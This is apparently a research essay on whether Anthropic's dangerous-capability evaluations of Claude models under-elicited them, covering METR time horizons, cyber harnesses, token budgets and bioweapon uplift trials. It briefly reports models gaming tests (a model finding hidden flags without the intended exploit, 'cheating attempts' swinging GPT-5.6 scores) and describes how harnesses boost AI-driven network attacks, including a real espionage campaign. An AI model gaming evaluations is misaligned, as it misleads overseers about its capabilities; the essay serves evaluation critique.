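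Anthropic uses two-to-eight-hour software tasks as a shortcut for ruling out the AI research thresholds, and the time horizons also provide an outside check on this shortcut. Claude 3.7 had a 50% time horizon of an hour and an 80% time horizon of about 10 minutes, which makes b about 0.77. The formula then predicts a 37% chance of success on a two-hour task and a 17% chance on an eight-hour one.

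Anthropic's own results were similar. Claude 3.7 solved 23% of 42 software problems that would each take a person more than an hour, below the 50% threshold, and it also missed the threshold for removing near-duplicate lines. METR, working independently with different scaffolds and a much larger set of tasks, also found that Claude 3.7 fell short in this range. Whatever caused the RE-Bench gap apparently did not lead Anthropic to badly misjudge Claude 3.7's general ability at software work.

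METR's figures would not support the same shortcut for Opus 4.5. The model's time horizon of more than five hours is in the middle of the two-to-eight-hour range, and even the lower end of the interval is almost three hours.

METR's hours overstate the model's ability, though, because the people it pays are new to each task. An engineer who already knew the code would often finish faster, so a task that METR counts as two hours long may take one of Anthropic's own engineers much less time. METR also chooses tasks that a computer can grade, and it has found that models do worse on messier work.

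Time horizons depend on average success, so keeping the best of several attempts could raise them, but perhaps by less than on RE-Bench. METR gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5 on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. The model always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Keeping the best run would have helped only with the mixed third, raising success from around half to around two thirds.

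### Did a better scaffold help?

METR runs most of these tests with two scaffolds of its own. ReAct is a simple loop in which the model takes an action, looks at the result and repeats. Before each step in Triframe, one copy of the model gives advice, several others propose actions and more copies rate the proposals.

Many people suspected that METR was underestimating Claude by not using Claude Code, Anthropic's commercial coding tool, which it has optimized for its own models. Claude Code has much more detailed prompts, encourages to-do lists for long tasks and can hand parts of the work to helper agents. If METR's scaffold was a major source of under-elicitation, Claude Code should have produced clearly better results.

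In February, METR (2026) published a comparison of Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and ReAct, which found no clear advantage for Claude Code. METR repeatedly resampled the results at random and recalculated both time horizons, and Claude Code came out ahead in 50.7% of the samples. With GPT-5, OpenAI's equivalent tool, Codex, beat Triframe in only 14.5% of samples. METR had also tried Claude Code with Claude 3.7 in April 2025, and later with Opus 4, without seeing a major improvement.

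The researcher tried to make this a fair test of Claude Code. The scoring program had rejected some correct answers because they contained stray spaces or line breaks, so the researcher rescored those runs. Claude Code might also have needed more tokens than the simpler scaffold. Both had a limit of 8 million, and Claude Code's results had not clearly leveled off at that limit. When the researcher raised it to 32 million, the time horizon barely changed. Anthropic's cards for Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 lacked this kind of check on token limits.

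Some of the failures look fixable. In one run, Opus 4.5 wrote a four-step plan, realized at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. In several other runs, it used up most of its limited queries with an automated script and forgot to print the results. The researcher thought small changes, such as a prompt telling the agent not to give up early, might moderately improve performance.

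This null result is good evidence against large under-elicitation on software tasks. METR replaced the part of the setup that critics most often blamed with the developer's own product and found no gain. Even a doubling of the time horizon would have equaled only about four months of progress, since METR estimates that time horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023.

It also makes a poor scaffold a less likely explanation of the RE-Bench gap. If a basic loop does as well as a polished commercial product, Anthropic's scaffold would have had to be quite bad to cut Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score by more than half. It could have been, because a single fault can ruin many runs. But the way METR combined its runs, the time it allowed and Anthropic's changes to the tasks become more plausible causes.

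This result is narrow, however. METR compared two competent scaffolds, and neither included fine-tuning or a best-of-k rule. People also normally use Claude Code interactively, checking and correcting its work, while METR left it to run alone. Claude 3.7's results with the Incalmo harness suggest that scaffolds matter more in hacking.

### How far to trust METR's numbers

A forum post titled *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* criticized METR's wide confidence intervals and its small number of long tasks. It also objected that METR had not tested Claude Code or Codex, but dropped this point after a reader mentioned that METR had. The other two criticisms are fair. The interval for Opus 4.5 runs from just under three hours to just over twelve. METR's enlarged set had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of them.

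This uncertainty affects the scaffold comparison less than it affects the time horizons. Most of it reflects how much the results might change with a different set of tasks. Claude Code and ReAct were tested on the same tasks, so an unusually easy set would have raised both time horizons.

Anthropic cited infrastructure as the reason its RE-Bench scores weren't comparable, and METR also measured how much infrastructure matters. METR was replacing Vivaria, its in-house system for running tests, with Inspect, a system from the UK's AI Security Institute. It ran five models on the original tasks in both. Claude 3.7's time horizon was 56 minutes in Vivaria and 59 in Inspect. Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164 minutes, and Opus 4.5's fell from 289 to 270. Only two models, both from OpenAI, had significantly different scores. They did better in Vivaria, and METR concluded they were somewhat sensitive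 to the scaffold and its prompts.

When a careful team changed its infrastructure but kept its tasks, time horizons moved by about a third at most. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's RE-Bench score differed by a factor of 2.4 between METR and Anthropic. Time horizons and RE-Bench scores aren't on the same scale, but ordinary infrastructure differences probably don't explain a gap that large unless something in Anthropic's setup was broken.

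METR's scores can also be too low. METR tries out scaffolds on a small group of practice tasks, fixes failures that seem unrelated to ability, and then runs the full set. This typically takes at least one to two weeks. METR has not optimized ReAct or Triframe for any family of models, so a team that spent months on Claude alone might get higher scores. A METR score higher than Anthropic's may be good evidence that Anthropic's was too low, but it is not an upper limit on what Claude can do.

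### The newest models

The time horizon is becoming less useful as a check on under-elicitation in 2026 models. METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released in February. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) described even the enlarged set of tasks as nearly saturated. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a time horizon of probably at least 16 hours, and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer. Once a model passes almost every task, a better scaffold can barely raise its score, even if the scaffold helps a lot on harder work.

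Scoring decisions now also have a large effect on results. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, and eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports a result of 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating attempts as failures and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. The second figure is about 24 times the first, a far larger gap than the one on RE-Bench.

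METR's list of evaluation reports includes none on a Claude model between April 2025 and September 2026, although METR published time horizons for several Claude models. It then tested Claude Opus 5.5 before release, using five tasks over ten business days of access (METR, 2026). One task was a restricted version of a popular competition to train a small language model as fast as possible, and another tested reasoning about conceptual arguments. METR wanted to know whether Opus 5.5 would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while Anthropic was developing the model.

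Anthropic concluded that Opus 5.5 was far from able to replace its research staff and that AI had not produced a sustained doubling of its pace of development. It described the external findings as consistent with this. The agreement is some evidence for these conclusions, especially since METR (2026) had criticized the evidence in an earlier Anthropic risk report. But METR called the evaluation preliminary, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR signed off on it. METR also had ten business days, about the minimum it needs for an ordinary time horizon measurement, which left little time to look for better ways of eliciting the model.

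In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research were also getting harder to measure. One alternative is to measure how much people get done with the model. In a pilot described in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly assigned participants to use Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 and gave them all eight hours to make the same fine-tuning script run faster. Participants with Fable 5 needed only about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast.

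Participants in a trial like this do much of the elicitation themselves. They write the prompts, notice when the model gets stuck, and throw away bad attempts, as they would at work. This avoids most of the argument over averages and best runs that makes the 0.21 and the 0.51 hard to compare. But the trial is slow and needs many people, and a participant who is bad at using the model can under-elicit it just as a bad scaffold can.

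## Cyber tests and what Claude did after release

METR found that changing the scaffold or quadrupling the token limit barely affected Opus 4.5's results on software tasks. Both can matter much more in hacking. The clearest example is in an Anthropic system card, and attackers and government testers have provided others since 2025.

### The hard challenges Anthropic skipped

Anthropic graded the hacking challenges it gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet by difficulty, estimating that an expert would need less than three hours for an easy one, three to five hours for a medium one and much longer for a hard one. A challenge counted as solved if the model succeeded at least once in up to 30 attempts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 13 of 23 easy challenges and 4 of 13 medium ones, compared with 11 and 2 for the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

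Anthropic did not run the hard challenges on Claude 3.7 because it had not done well enough on the medium ones. Anthropic would have run them if Claude 3.7 had solved medium challenges in at least three categories, including both attacks on networks and attacks on flawed programs running on a server, or if security experts had judged that the model would significantly help unsophisticated attackers. Claude 3.7 solved medium challenges about websites and cryptography but none in the two required categories, which had only two medium challenges each.

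Four challenges largely determined whether Anthropic tested anything harder. A fault in the setup for those four would have lowered the medium score and led Anthropic to skip the tests most likely to reveal the fault.

The results for the next models show that a model can fail medium challenges and still solve hard ones, so the rule is not safe. Across all categories in the Claude 4 card, Sonnet 4 solved 2 of 15 medium challenges and 2 of 14 hard ones, nearly the same rate. It solved no medium challenge in either required category, so under the Claude 3.7 rule Anthropic would probably never have seen its two hard successes. Opus 4 failed both medium challenges in reverse engineering and then solved the hard one. The grades reflect how difficult the challenges are for people, which may differ from how difficult they are for models.

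The rule probably had little effect on the verdict on Claude 3.7. The two hard tests Sonnet 4 passed were both in cryptography, which Anthropic considers less relevant to catastrophic risk than attacks on networks. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 under ASL-2 safeguards and was unsure whether the kind of cyberattack it was testing for would count as catastrophic.

Not every error in these tests lowered the score. In one challenge, Claude 3.7 searched the file system and found the hidden text without using the flaw it was supposed to exploit.

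### What the harness added

Bad luck probably does not explain why Claude 3.7 failed all four of its network challenges. With even a 2.5% chance of success on each attempt, it would have failed all 120 attempts (30 per challenge) only about 5% of the time.

But with the Incalmo harness, which Carnegie Mellon University researchers helped develop, the model extracted all the target data in two of three larger simulated networks of 25 to 50 machines. Anthropic included these results in the totals. Without the harness, the model solved 12 of 22 easy challenges and 3 of 11 medium ones.

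Anthropic wrote that Claude 3.7 struggled to chain steps together in the network challenges. With Incalmo, it chained many steps across networks of up to 48 machines. Both can be true because a model that plans well enough to attack a network can still score zero if it keeps making small mistakes. If an attack takes ten steps in a row, a model that carries out each step correctly 60% of the time completes the attack in 0.6^10, or about 0.6%, of attempts. If a harness raises the success rate of each step to 95%, the model completes the attack in 0.95^10, or about 60%, of attempts.

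The case for hidden ability is weakened by the fact that Incalmo made some of the low-level decisions as well as carrying them out. In its next card, Anthropic described Incalmo as "expert-distilled", meaning that specialists had built their knowledge into it. Anthropic also noted that the harness did not yet work outside these scenarios. For these reasons, it treated the results as a foreshadowing of the role that models might soon play in cyberattacks and defense, not as a sign of immediate harm.

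The two sets of tests also used different networks, so the contrast is weaker evidence than if the same model had scored higher on the same task. A cleaner experiment would run Claude 3.7 on the same three networks with and without Incalmo. Still, Claude 3.7 could probably choose a sensible next move in an attack much more reliably than it could carry out the move. An attacker who can build or obtain such a harness gets the combined performance, so the difference matters less for safety than it might seem. In June 2025, Anthropic reported more generally that models not specially trained in hacking could attack networks of dozens of machines when given a suitable toolkit.

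Even the harness results may have been too low, because the model tended to stop before it had all the data, and an attacker could tell it to continue.

### From Claude 4 to Opus 4.5

The table compares the published results. Cybench is a public set of 40 challenges from hacking competitions. The graded challenges for the Claude 4 models include those from Cybench, so the Claude 4 results are not directly comparable with the Claude 3.7 figures.

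| Model | Graded challenges | Cybench | Simulated networks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 13 of 23 easy, 4 of 13 medium, hard not run | 15 of 34 | All data in 2 of 3, with Incalmo |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 21 of 29 easy, 2 of 15 medium, 2 of 14 hard | 22 of 39 | Not tested |
| Claude Opus 4 | 23 of 29 easy, 5 of 15 medium, 3 of 14 hard | 22 of 39 | "Generally higher" than Claude 3.7, with Incalmo |
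| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Near zero on expert-level challenges with one attempt | 60% with one attempt | Without Incalmo: partial success, and nothing in five further networks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Charts only | 82% with one attempt | No result given |

Anthropic concluded that the Claude 4 models did not show "catastrophically risky capabilities in the cyber domain". It also reported that a Claude model had solved a network challenge without assistance for the first time. Anthropic called the simulated networks a key indicator of catastrophic risk but gave no figures for Opus 4. In *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*, Stein-Perlman noted that Claude 3.7 had already passed two of the three networks, inferred that Opus 4 must have done very well, and found Anthropic's reasons for ruling out danger unclear.

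Two months later, Anthropic's *Detailed cyber evaluations of Claude 4* (2025) summarized further work with the security company Pattern Labs (now Irregular). Opus 4 was much better than earlier models at changing its approach when something failed, and it consistently completed multi-step attacks that earlier models had failed to complete. It still lost track of long plans when it ran into unexpected obstacles.

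In its most direct admission about cyber elicitation, Anthropic wrote in the Sonnet 4.5 card that relaxed token limits, better scaffolding and repeated trials "may already constitute a sizable overhang", meaning that existing tests might not capture everything the models could do. But Anthropic left out two of these improvements in some of the tests behind its verdict. It scored Irregular's challenges on a single attempt, though it had allowed the Claude 4 models 30. On the simulated networks, it replaced the Incalmo harness with an ordinary command line because it judged that models had improved enough to work without the harness.

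Sonnet 4.5 obtained valuable data in networks where earlier Claude models had obtained none, but it got none in five others. Anthropic took this failure as a sign of "a critical gap" in the model's ability to run mostly autonomous attacks, and concluded that Sonnet 4.5 was very unlikely to enable a catastrophic cyber operation. Anthropic did not report how the model would have done on those five networks with a harness, although a harness had apparently made a large difference to Claude 3.7. Incalmo might not have worked on those networks, however. The result is good evidence of what Sonnet 4.5 can do with a command line, but much weaker evidence of what it could do for an attacker who builds tools for it.

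On Cybench, anyone who could run a weaker model many times could get roughly the performance of a newer one. Anthropic reported that Sonnet 4.5 solved 76.5% of the challenges with ten attempts, compared with 35.9% for Claude 3.7. With 30 attempts, Sonnet 4.5 solved just over 80%, about the same as Opus 4.5 managed with one attempt two months later on a slightly different selection.

For Opus 4.5, Anthropic repeated the verdict on Claude 4 almost word for word. It also reused a six-month-old sentence about the first unassisted success on a network challenge. The descriptions mention 15 web challenges and 4 network challenges, while the charts show results out of 13 and 6. Anthropic again called the simulated networks a key indicator but published no results for them. The verdict on Opus 4.5 may well be correct, but readers cannot check it against the test that Anthropic considered most informative.

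### Intrusions with Claude's help

In August 2025, before releasing Opus 4.5, Anthropic reported that it had caught criminals using Claude to carry out extortion attempts. The case shows that the models were useful to criminals, but Anthropic's short account in the Opus 4.5 card omits which model they used and how much of the work people did themselves, so it reveals little about any particular test score.

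Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a more informative case. Anthropic assessed with high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code to target roughly thirty organizations, and the group succeeded in a few cases. The attackers used Claude to carry out the attacks, not just for advice, and Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the work. PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* reported that some security experts doubted this.

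Even if the estimate is right, the share of the work done by the model is a poor measure of its autonomy, because the remaining 10–20% could include the hardest decisions, such as which organizations to attack and what to do when the model gets stuck.

baybar, in *baybar's shortform*, compared the campaign with the Sonnet 4.5 card, in which Anthropic reported feedback from expert testers that the model could not conduct "mostly-autonomous or advanced cyber operations". In baybar's view, the attack proved that it could. The dates don't support this version of the argument. Anthropic detected the activity in mid-September 2025, before it released Sonnet 4.5, so the attackers were probably using Opus 4.1 or an older model.

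This increases the tension in one respect, because the attackers apparently achieved a lot with a weaker model than Sonnet 4.5. But they had also built an automation framework that connected Claude to existing open-source hacking tools and kept track of the operation. The model had nothing comparable in the Sonnet 4.5 tests on simulated networks. Both findings can therefore be true, because a model may be unable to run an attack from a bare command line and still carry out most of one when skilled people build a system around it.

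The verdict that applied to the attackers' model was only that Claude 4 did not have catastrophic cyber capabilities, and the campaign does not refute that. Anthropic's threshold for a catastrophe is hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths in a single incident, and an espionage campaign with a few successful break-ins falls far short of it. The campaign does suggest that the Incalmo tests were closer to real attacks than the tests without a harness. Anthropic had given no Incalmo figures for Opus 4, and it stopped using the harness with the next major model.

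Anthropic wrote that its evaluations had already shown cyber capabilities doubling in six months, but that it was still struck by how quickly they had developed at scale. In the Opus 4.5 card, it acknowledged the extortion case and the espionage campaign. It wrote that the threat might change as models became more autonomous, and it promised to keep testing.

### Finding flaws in real software

Testers and attackers who search for unknown flaws in software can easily check their results, because a program that crashes on a particular input has a bug. CyberGym, a benchmark built from past flaws in real software, tests whether a model can reproduce a known flaw from a description. The model gets separate credit if it happens to find a different flaw that the official fix did not remove.

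CyberGym provides the strongest kind of evidence of under-elicitation because two teams tested the same model on it. Anthropic got a better result from Sonnet 4 than the benchmark's creators had, so in this case the outside team had under-elicited Claude. The creators had limited the model to 100 steps and 2,048 tokens of output. Anthropic let it read 200,000 tokens at a time and, when it ran out of room, replaced its earlier work with a summary, up to ten times, spending no more than $2 per attempt. Anthropic thought its better scaffold and looser token limits explained the improvement.

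According to The Decoder's *Reasoning models like Claude Sonnet 4.5 are getting better*, Sonnet 4 found new flaws about 2% of the time and Sonnet 4.5 about 5%. With repeated attempts, Sonnet 4.5 found them in more than a third of the projects. If each of 30 attempts had an independent 5% chance of success in every project, it would have found flaws in 79% of them. The lower result suggests that Sonnet 4.5 found flaws fairly easily in some projects and hardly ever in others.

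Results also depended on the working method. Sonnet 4.5 found 197 crashes during the CyberGym tests, and Anthropic asked it to assess which were serious. When it had to assess all of them at once, it took shortcuts and did poor work. When Anthropic had it improve its method over about 30 rounds, without a person supplying the improvements, it did much better and picked out six promising candidates in around three hours.

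A commenter on Stein-Perlman's post wrote that Sonnet 4 could find previously unknown flaws and that anyone who failed to get it to do so had a "skill issue". The commenter was already reporting some of the flaws. This is only an anecdote, but it fits the CyberGym results.

Later tests of Sonnet 4.5 in simulated networks also suggested real skill. In January 2026, Anthropic reported that the model could recognize a publicly known flaw and exploit it without looking anything up (quoted in botwerks, *claude's getting better at evil*, 2026). Such a model could attack organizations that are slow to install updates, even if it cannot discover new flaws.

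### How much more tokens help

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has done the most systematic work on token limits. For *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI and Irregular reran some of their private hacking tasks with much larger token budgets than usual. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when it raised the limit from 10 million tokens per attempt to its maximum of 50 million. Older models also improved, but less.

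AISI found that each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. If a model succeeds at rate s with a budget of T₀ tokens and gains c points per doubling, then with T tokens:

success rate ≈ s + c × log₂(T / T₀)

As an illustration, AISI described a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens per attempt and 30% with 50 million. That is about 4.6 doublings of the budget, with a gain of about 5.4 percentage points per doubling. Someone who saw only the 5% score would think the model nearly useless, but a 30% score might be enough to change a risk assessment. At that rate, gaining another 5.4 points would require another 50 million tokens per attempt.

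Cost is not much of an obstacle for an attacker. At the 50 million limit, AISI paid about $10 per attempt on average and never more than $60. Testers pay much more in total because they have to run many tasks several times each.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) extended this work to ten models and 71 capture-the-flag tasks. The Claude models were Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Each model had five attempts per task, worked without human help and learned only whether it had succeeded. All ten were still improving at 50 million tokens, so even these scores were probably below what the models could do.

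On one software engineering benchmark, by contrast, nearly doubling an already large token budget added only 0.3 percentage points, which is consistent with METR's finding with Opus 4.5. Token limits therefore matter more for Anthropic's cyber scores than for its coding scores, which makes it more serious that the Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 system cards don't report them.

More tokens did not help every model on every task. AISI also built The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a person about 20 hours. Sonnet 4.5 stopped making progress before the 100-million-token limit, and McFadyen and colleagues thought it had probably reached the limits of its ability. This supports Anthropic's view that Sonnet 4.5 could not run long attacks alone. But the testers used a simple general scaffold, and a specialized harness might have helped.

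McFadyen and colleagues also measured which capture-the-flag tasks each model could solve in at least two of five attempts. Newer models solved more tasks, especially hard ones, and did so more reliably. They tended to use fewer tokens on tasks they could solve. Some of the progress since 2025 must therefore come from stronger models, even though the older ones had unused potential.

### Was Mythos Preview stronger or just better used?

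Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, is a good test of that distinction. CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* reports that the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic's verdict on Opus 4.5 had been reassuring, but the company considered Mythos Preview dangerous enough to restrict access to selected organizations, which would use it to secure their software under a program called Project Glasswing. If older Claude models could have done the same with equal effort, their system cards had omitted a serious danger.

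Mythos Preview was clearly stronger in simulated attacks. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a test in which AISI told the model to attack, gave it network access and let it work alone. It was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts and averaging 22 steps. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps with the same limit of 100 million tokens, so a larger token budget cannot explain the gap. The simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so Mythos Preview might do worse against a well-protected company.

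AISI's time horizons support the same conclusion. AISI calculated that, in February 2026, the length of the hacking tasks that leading models could complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Mythos Preview was well above this trend. Since the limit was fixed and small, the model must have used each token more effectively.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 benchmarks, most of which measured the ability to exploit flaws, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months). In *Claude Mythos #3*, thezvi did not consider this a break in the trend after accounting for the model's larger size and the time since earlier releases, but agreed that its cyber capabilities had become quite scary. IAPS's *Mythos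 and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* says that Opus 4.6 had already been a notable jump in February. On any of these accounts, the newer models were better at exploiting flaws, and better testing of Opus 4.5 would probably not have revealed capabilities like those of Mythos.

Some of the confusion came from testing two versions of the model. AISI's first tests used an early snapshot, which failed to complete a second simulated network called Cooling Tower. The version Anthropic gave its partners in April completed it in three of ten attempts. A reader who did not know about the two snapshots could mistake this improvement for better elicitation of the same model.

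The case is less clear for finding flaws. At 21 major organizations, the number of serious flaws recorded was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing also provided up to $100 million in credits for using the model. Epoch AI pointed out that the organizations might have found many of these flaws with older models if they had spent as much looking for them.

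Two pieces of evidence support this possibility. The security startup AISLE reported that even some small, freely available models could recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. This is weak evidence, since recognizing a flaw is easier than finding it in a large program. The other evidence comes from curl, a heavily checked data-transfer program whose maintainers had already used several AI scanners. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model found problems better than the earlier tools had.

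Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage probably lay more in raising fewer false alarms and judging which flaws were serious. That advantage comes partly from its skill at exploitation, because a working exploit proves that a flaw is real. Opus 4.5 and its predecessors may therefore have been more useful for finding flaws than people realized before Project Glasswing paid for a large search. The public evidence Epoch AI compiled does not include the test that would settle this, which is to give an older Claude model the same software and the same budget.

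## Biology tests, trials with people and outside checks

In the hacking tests, Anthropic's engineers decided which tools Claude had and how long it could work. In an uplift trial, the result also depends on how well the participants use the model.

### How Anthropic ran the trials

To test Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic gave participants 12 hours over two days to write a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, and the other group also had a version of Claude without safeguards. Some participants were Anthropic employees and others came from an outside contractor, Sepal AI. All participants could use any software but got no help with it. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans with a detailed rubric covering the key steps.

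The trial for the Claude 4 models was similar. Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten outside participants up to two days. They again got no guidance or hints about tools, though they could use extended thinking and Claude's research tools. Uplift is the average score with Claude divided by the average score of the control group. The last column of the table shows what the uplift would have been if every participant with Claude had written a perfect plan.

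| Trial | Control group | With Claude | Uplift | Highest possible uplift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Sepal AI participants | 24% | 50% | 2.1× | 4.2× |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic employees | 27% | 57% | 2.1× | 3.7× |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 25% | 42% | 1.70× | 4.0× |
| Claude Opus 4 | 25% | 63% | 2.53× | 4.0× |

Every plan in these trials contained critical failures, including the best one from the Claude 3.7 trials, which scored 91%.

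### A danger level no plan could reach

Anthropic's threat analysis suggested that an uplift of 5× or more would create significant additional risk and that 2.8× or less would keep the risk acceptable. But a ratio of two scores has a ceiling:

highest possible uplift = 100% / control score

With a control score of 25%, a perfect plan gives an uplift of only 4×. None of these trials could have reached 5×, which would have required a control score of 20% or less. An average score of 70% would have been enough to reach 2.8×.

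In the Claude 4 card, Anthropic gave "raw uplift ≥ 0.8" as an alternative to 5×. If this means a gain of 80 percentage points over the control group, it was also impossible, since the control group's 25% plus 80 points is 105%. Anthropic may instead have meant an average score of 80%, which it had registered before the Claude 3.7 trials as a sign that a model needed ASL-3 safeguards. That score was possible and corresponds to an uplift of 3.2×.

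The mismatch probably arose because Anthropic derived the 5× figure for a "real-world" trial and then applied it to written plans. In the real world, few people would succeed without help, so the success rate could multiply many times. A rubric gives partial credit, which reduces the ratio between scores with and without Claude. Suppose a plan has three essential steps, and people get each one right 25% of the time without Claude and 63% of the time with it. The chance of getting all three right rises from 1.6% to 25%, a factor of 16, but the average score rises only 2.5 times. But real-world success also takes laboratory skill, materials and persistence, which a written plan leaves out and Claude may do little to provide.

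Opus 4's uplift of 2.53× was below even the 2.8× level, but Anthropic considered it too close to rule out the need for ASL-3 safeguards.

That caution was justified, because the ratio is very sensitive to the control score. If the control group had averaged 22.5% instead of 25%, Opus 4 would have reached 2.8×. Anthropic reported both averages with a range of ± 13 points but didn't define the range. If it is a standard deviation and each group had nine people, each average has a standard error of about 4.3 points, and the uplift has a standard error of about 0.47. That would put 2.8× only about half a standard error above the measured uplift.

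Sonnet 4 was further below 2.8×. Anthropic acknowledged that the snapshot in Sonnet 4's trial was probably weaker than the released model, but the released model would have had to raise the average from 42% to 70% to reach 2.8×. That would have put it ahead of Opus 4, which seems unlikely given how the two models compared on most other biology tests.

### A new rubric for the same model

Deloitte updated its rubric between the two rounds of trials. Under the new rubric, the uplift for Claude 3.7 fell from about 2.1× to 1.53×. Deloitte apparently regraded the existing plans, so neither the model nor the quality of the elicitation had changed.

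The drop of 0.57 is more than three times the difference between Claude 3.7 (1.53×) and Sonnet 4 (1.70×) under the new rubric, and more than half the difference between Claude 3.7 and Opus 4. Anyone comparing the originally published figures would have concluded that Sonnet 4 was less helpful than the model it replaced. Anthropic avoided this mistake by publishing the regraded result.

However, it did not adjust the 2.8× and 5× levels. If the old rubric had raised Opus 4's uplift in the same proportion as Claude 3.7's, the result would have been about 3.5×, well above the 2.8× level. This estimate is crude because a rubric can affect good and bad plans differently. But a fixed threshold is not very informative if a change of rubric can shift the measured uplift by more than a quarter.

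### Users, time and expertise

A group's average score can hide how much a capable user gets out of a model. Among the Anthropic employees in the Claude 3.7 trial, scores varied much more with Claude (± 20 points) than without it (± 9 points). One participant using Claude scored 91%, about 3.4 times the average for employees without it. A single result is weak evidence, since that person might have done well without Claude. Still, a determined attacker would have far longer than the two days participants had to learn what the best of them did differently.

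More time does not necessarily increase the measured uplift, though. For Opus 4.5, Anthropic reported a trial relevant to the higher weapons threshold, in which experts with PhD-level training wrote a protocol for reconstructing a challenging virus. They had four days, up from two in the earlier Opus 4 trial. They scored 0.668 with Opus 4.5, compared with 0.498 with Opus 4 and 0.403 with Claude 3.7.

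The average score rose by about a third from Opus 4 to Opus 4.5, but the uplift rose only from 1.82× to 1.97× because the control group also scored higher. Dividing the scores by the uplifts gives control averages of about 0.27 in the two-day trial and 0.34 in the four-day trial, a difference Anthropic attributed to the extra time. Two more days would probably have helped people with Opus 4 as well, so the 0.498 score likely understates what experts could have done with Opus 4 in four days.

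Anthropic had preregistered an uplift above 2× as an important signal of increasing capability. Opus 4.5's uplift was 1.97×. It would have reached 2× if the control group's average had been about half a percentage point lower, a difference too small for a trial of this kind to measure. Anthropic called the 2× threshold highly conservative because a single critical failure would probably ruin a protocol, and the protocols written with Opus 4.5 averaged 5.8 critical failures.

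Anthropic ran no uplift trials or outside expert tests for Sonnet 4.5 and relied instead on automated comparisons with Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. This was reasonable for the lower weapons threshold, since Anthropic applied ASL-3 safeguards anyway, but for the higher threshold it had no direct measure of what people could do with the model.

### LAB-Bench with and without tools

LAB-Bench requires no participants, so adding tools to it is much easier than repeating a trial. Anthropic used four of its tasks: interpreting figures, finding errors in laboratory protocols, working with DNA and protein sequences, and planning molecular cloning (copying and joining pieces of DNA). It set the threshold at human-level performance on all four by a "well-elicited model", but ran the test without search or bioinformatics tools. The model was therefore not well elicited, because it lacked standard software for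 the tasks.

Anthropic said in the Claude 3.7 card that LAB-Bench was no longer valid for ruling out risk. The cards for Claude 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 kept the threshold and the note about missing tools but did not repeat that warning. Opus 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 each matched or beat the human baseline on three of the four tasks and stayed below the threshold only because of the figure task.

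Anthropic did add one tool for Opus 4.5, which let the model crop a figure to see part of it more closely. With this tool, the model scored 0.69 on the figure task, still below the human baseline. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic dropped the biology tests that Opus 4.5 had saturated, and LAB-Bench no longer appears in its list.

The American and British AI safety institutes had tested the effect of tools before any of these cards came out. Their joint report on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) describes running LAB-Bench with and without tools. The American team gave the model a Python interpreter with packages for handling sequences and simulating cloning. The team read the logs of trial runs, identified common errors and adjusted the setup before the full test.

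The model was significantly worse than human experts at the sequence questions without tools, but slightly better than them with tools. Since only the tools differed, this is clear evidence that the test without tools under-elicited the model. The test with tools is also a fairer comparison, because the experts had been allowed to use outside tools for these questions.

Seven months later, Anthropic described Sonnet 4, a newer model, as "nearing the human baseline" on LAB-Bench without tools. Anthropic and the American team may have calculated that baseline differently. The American team credited people with the expected score of a random guess on skipped questions, which raised the human baseline. Even so, a reader of the Claude 4 card could easily think that Claude was still approaching a level it had already passed on sequence work.

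Tools had no clear effect on the cloning questions, but the test had only 33 of them, against 600 on sequences. At an accuracy near 50%, the standard error is about nine percentage points with 33 questions and two with 600, so the test could have missed a moderate improvement on cloning. The American team thought that web search, access to scientific papers and more specialized tools would probably raise the model's scores further.

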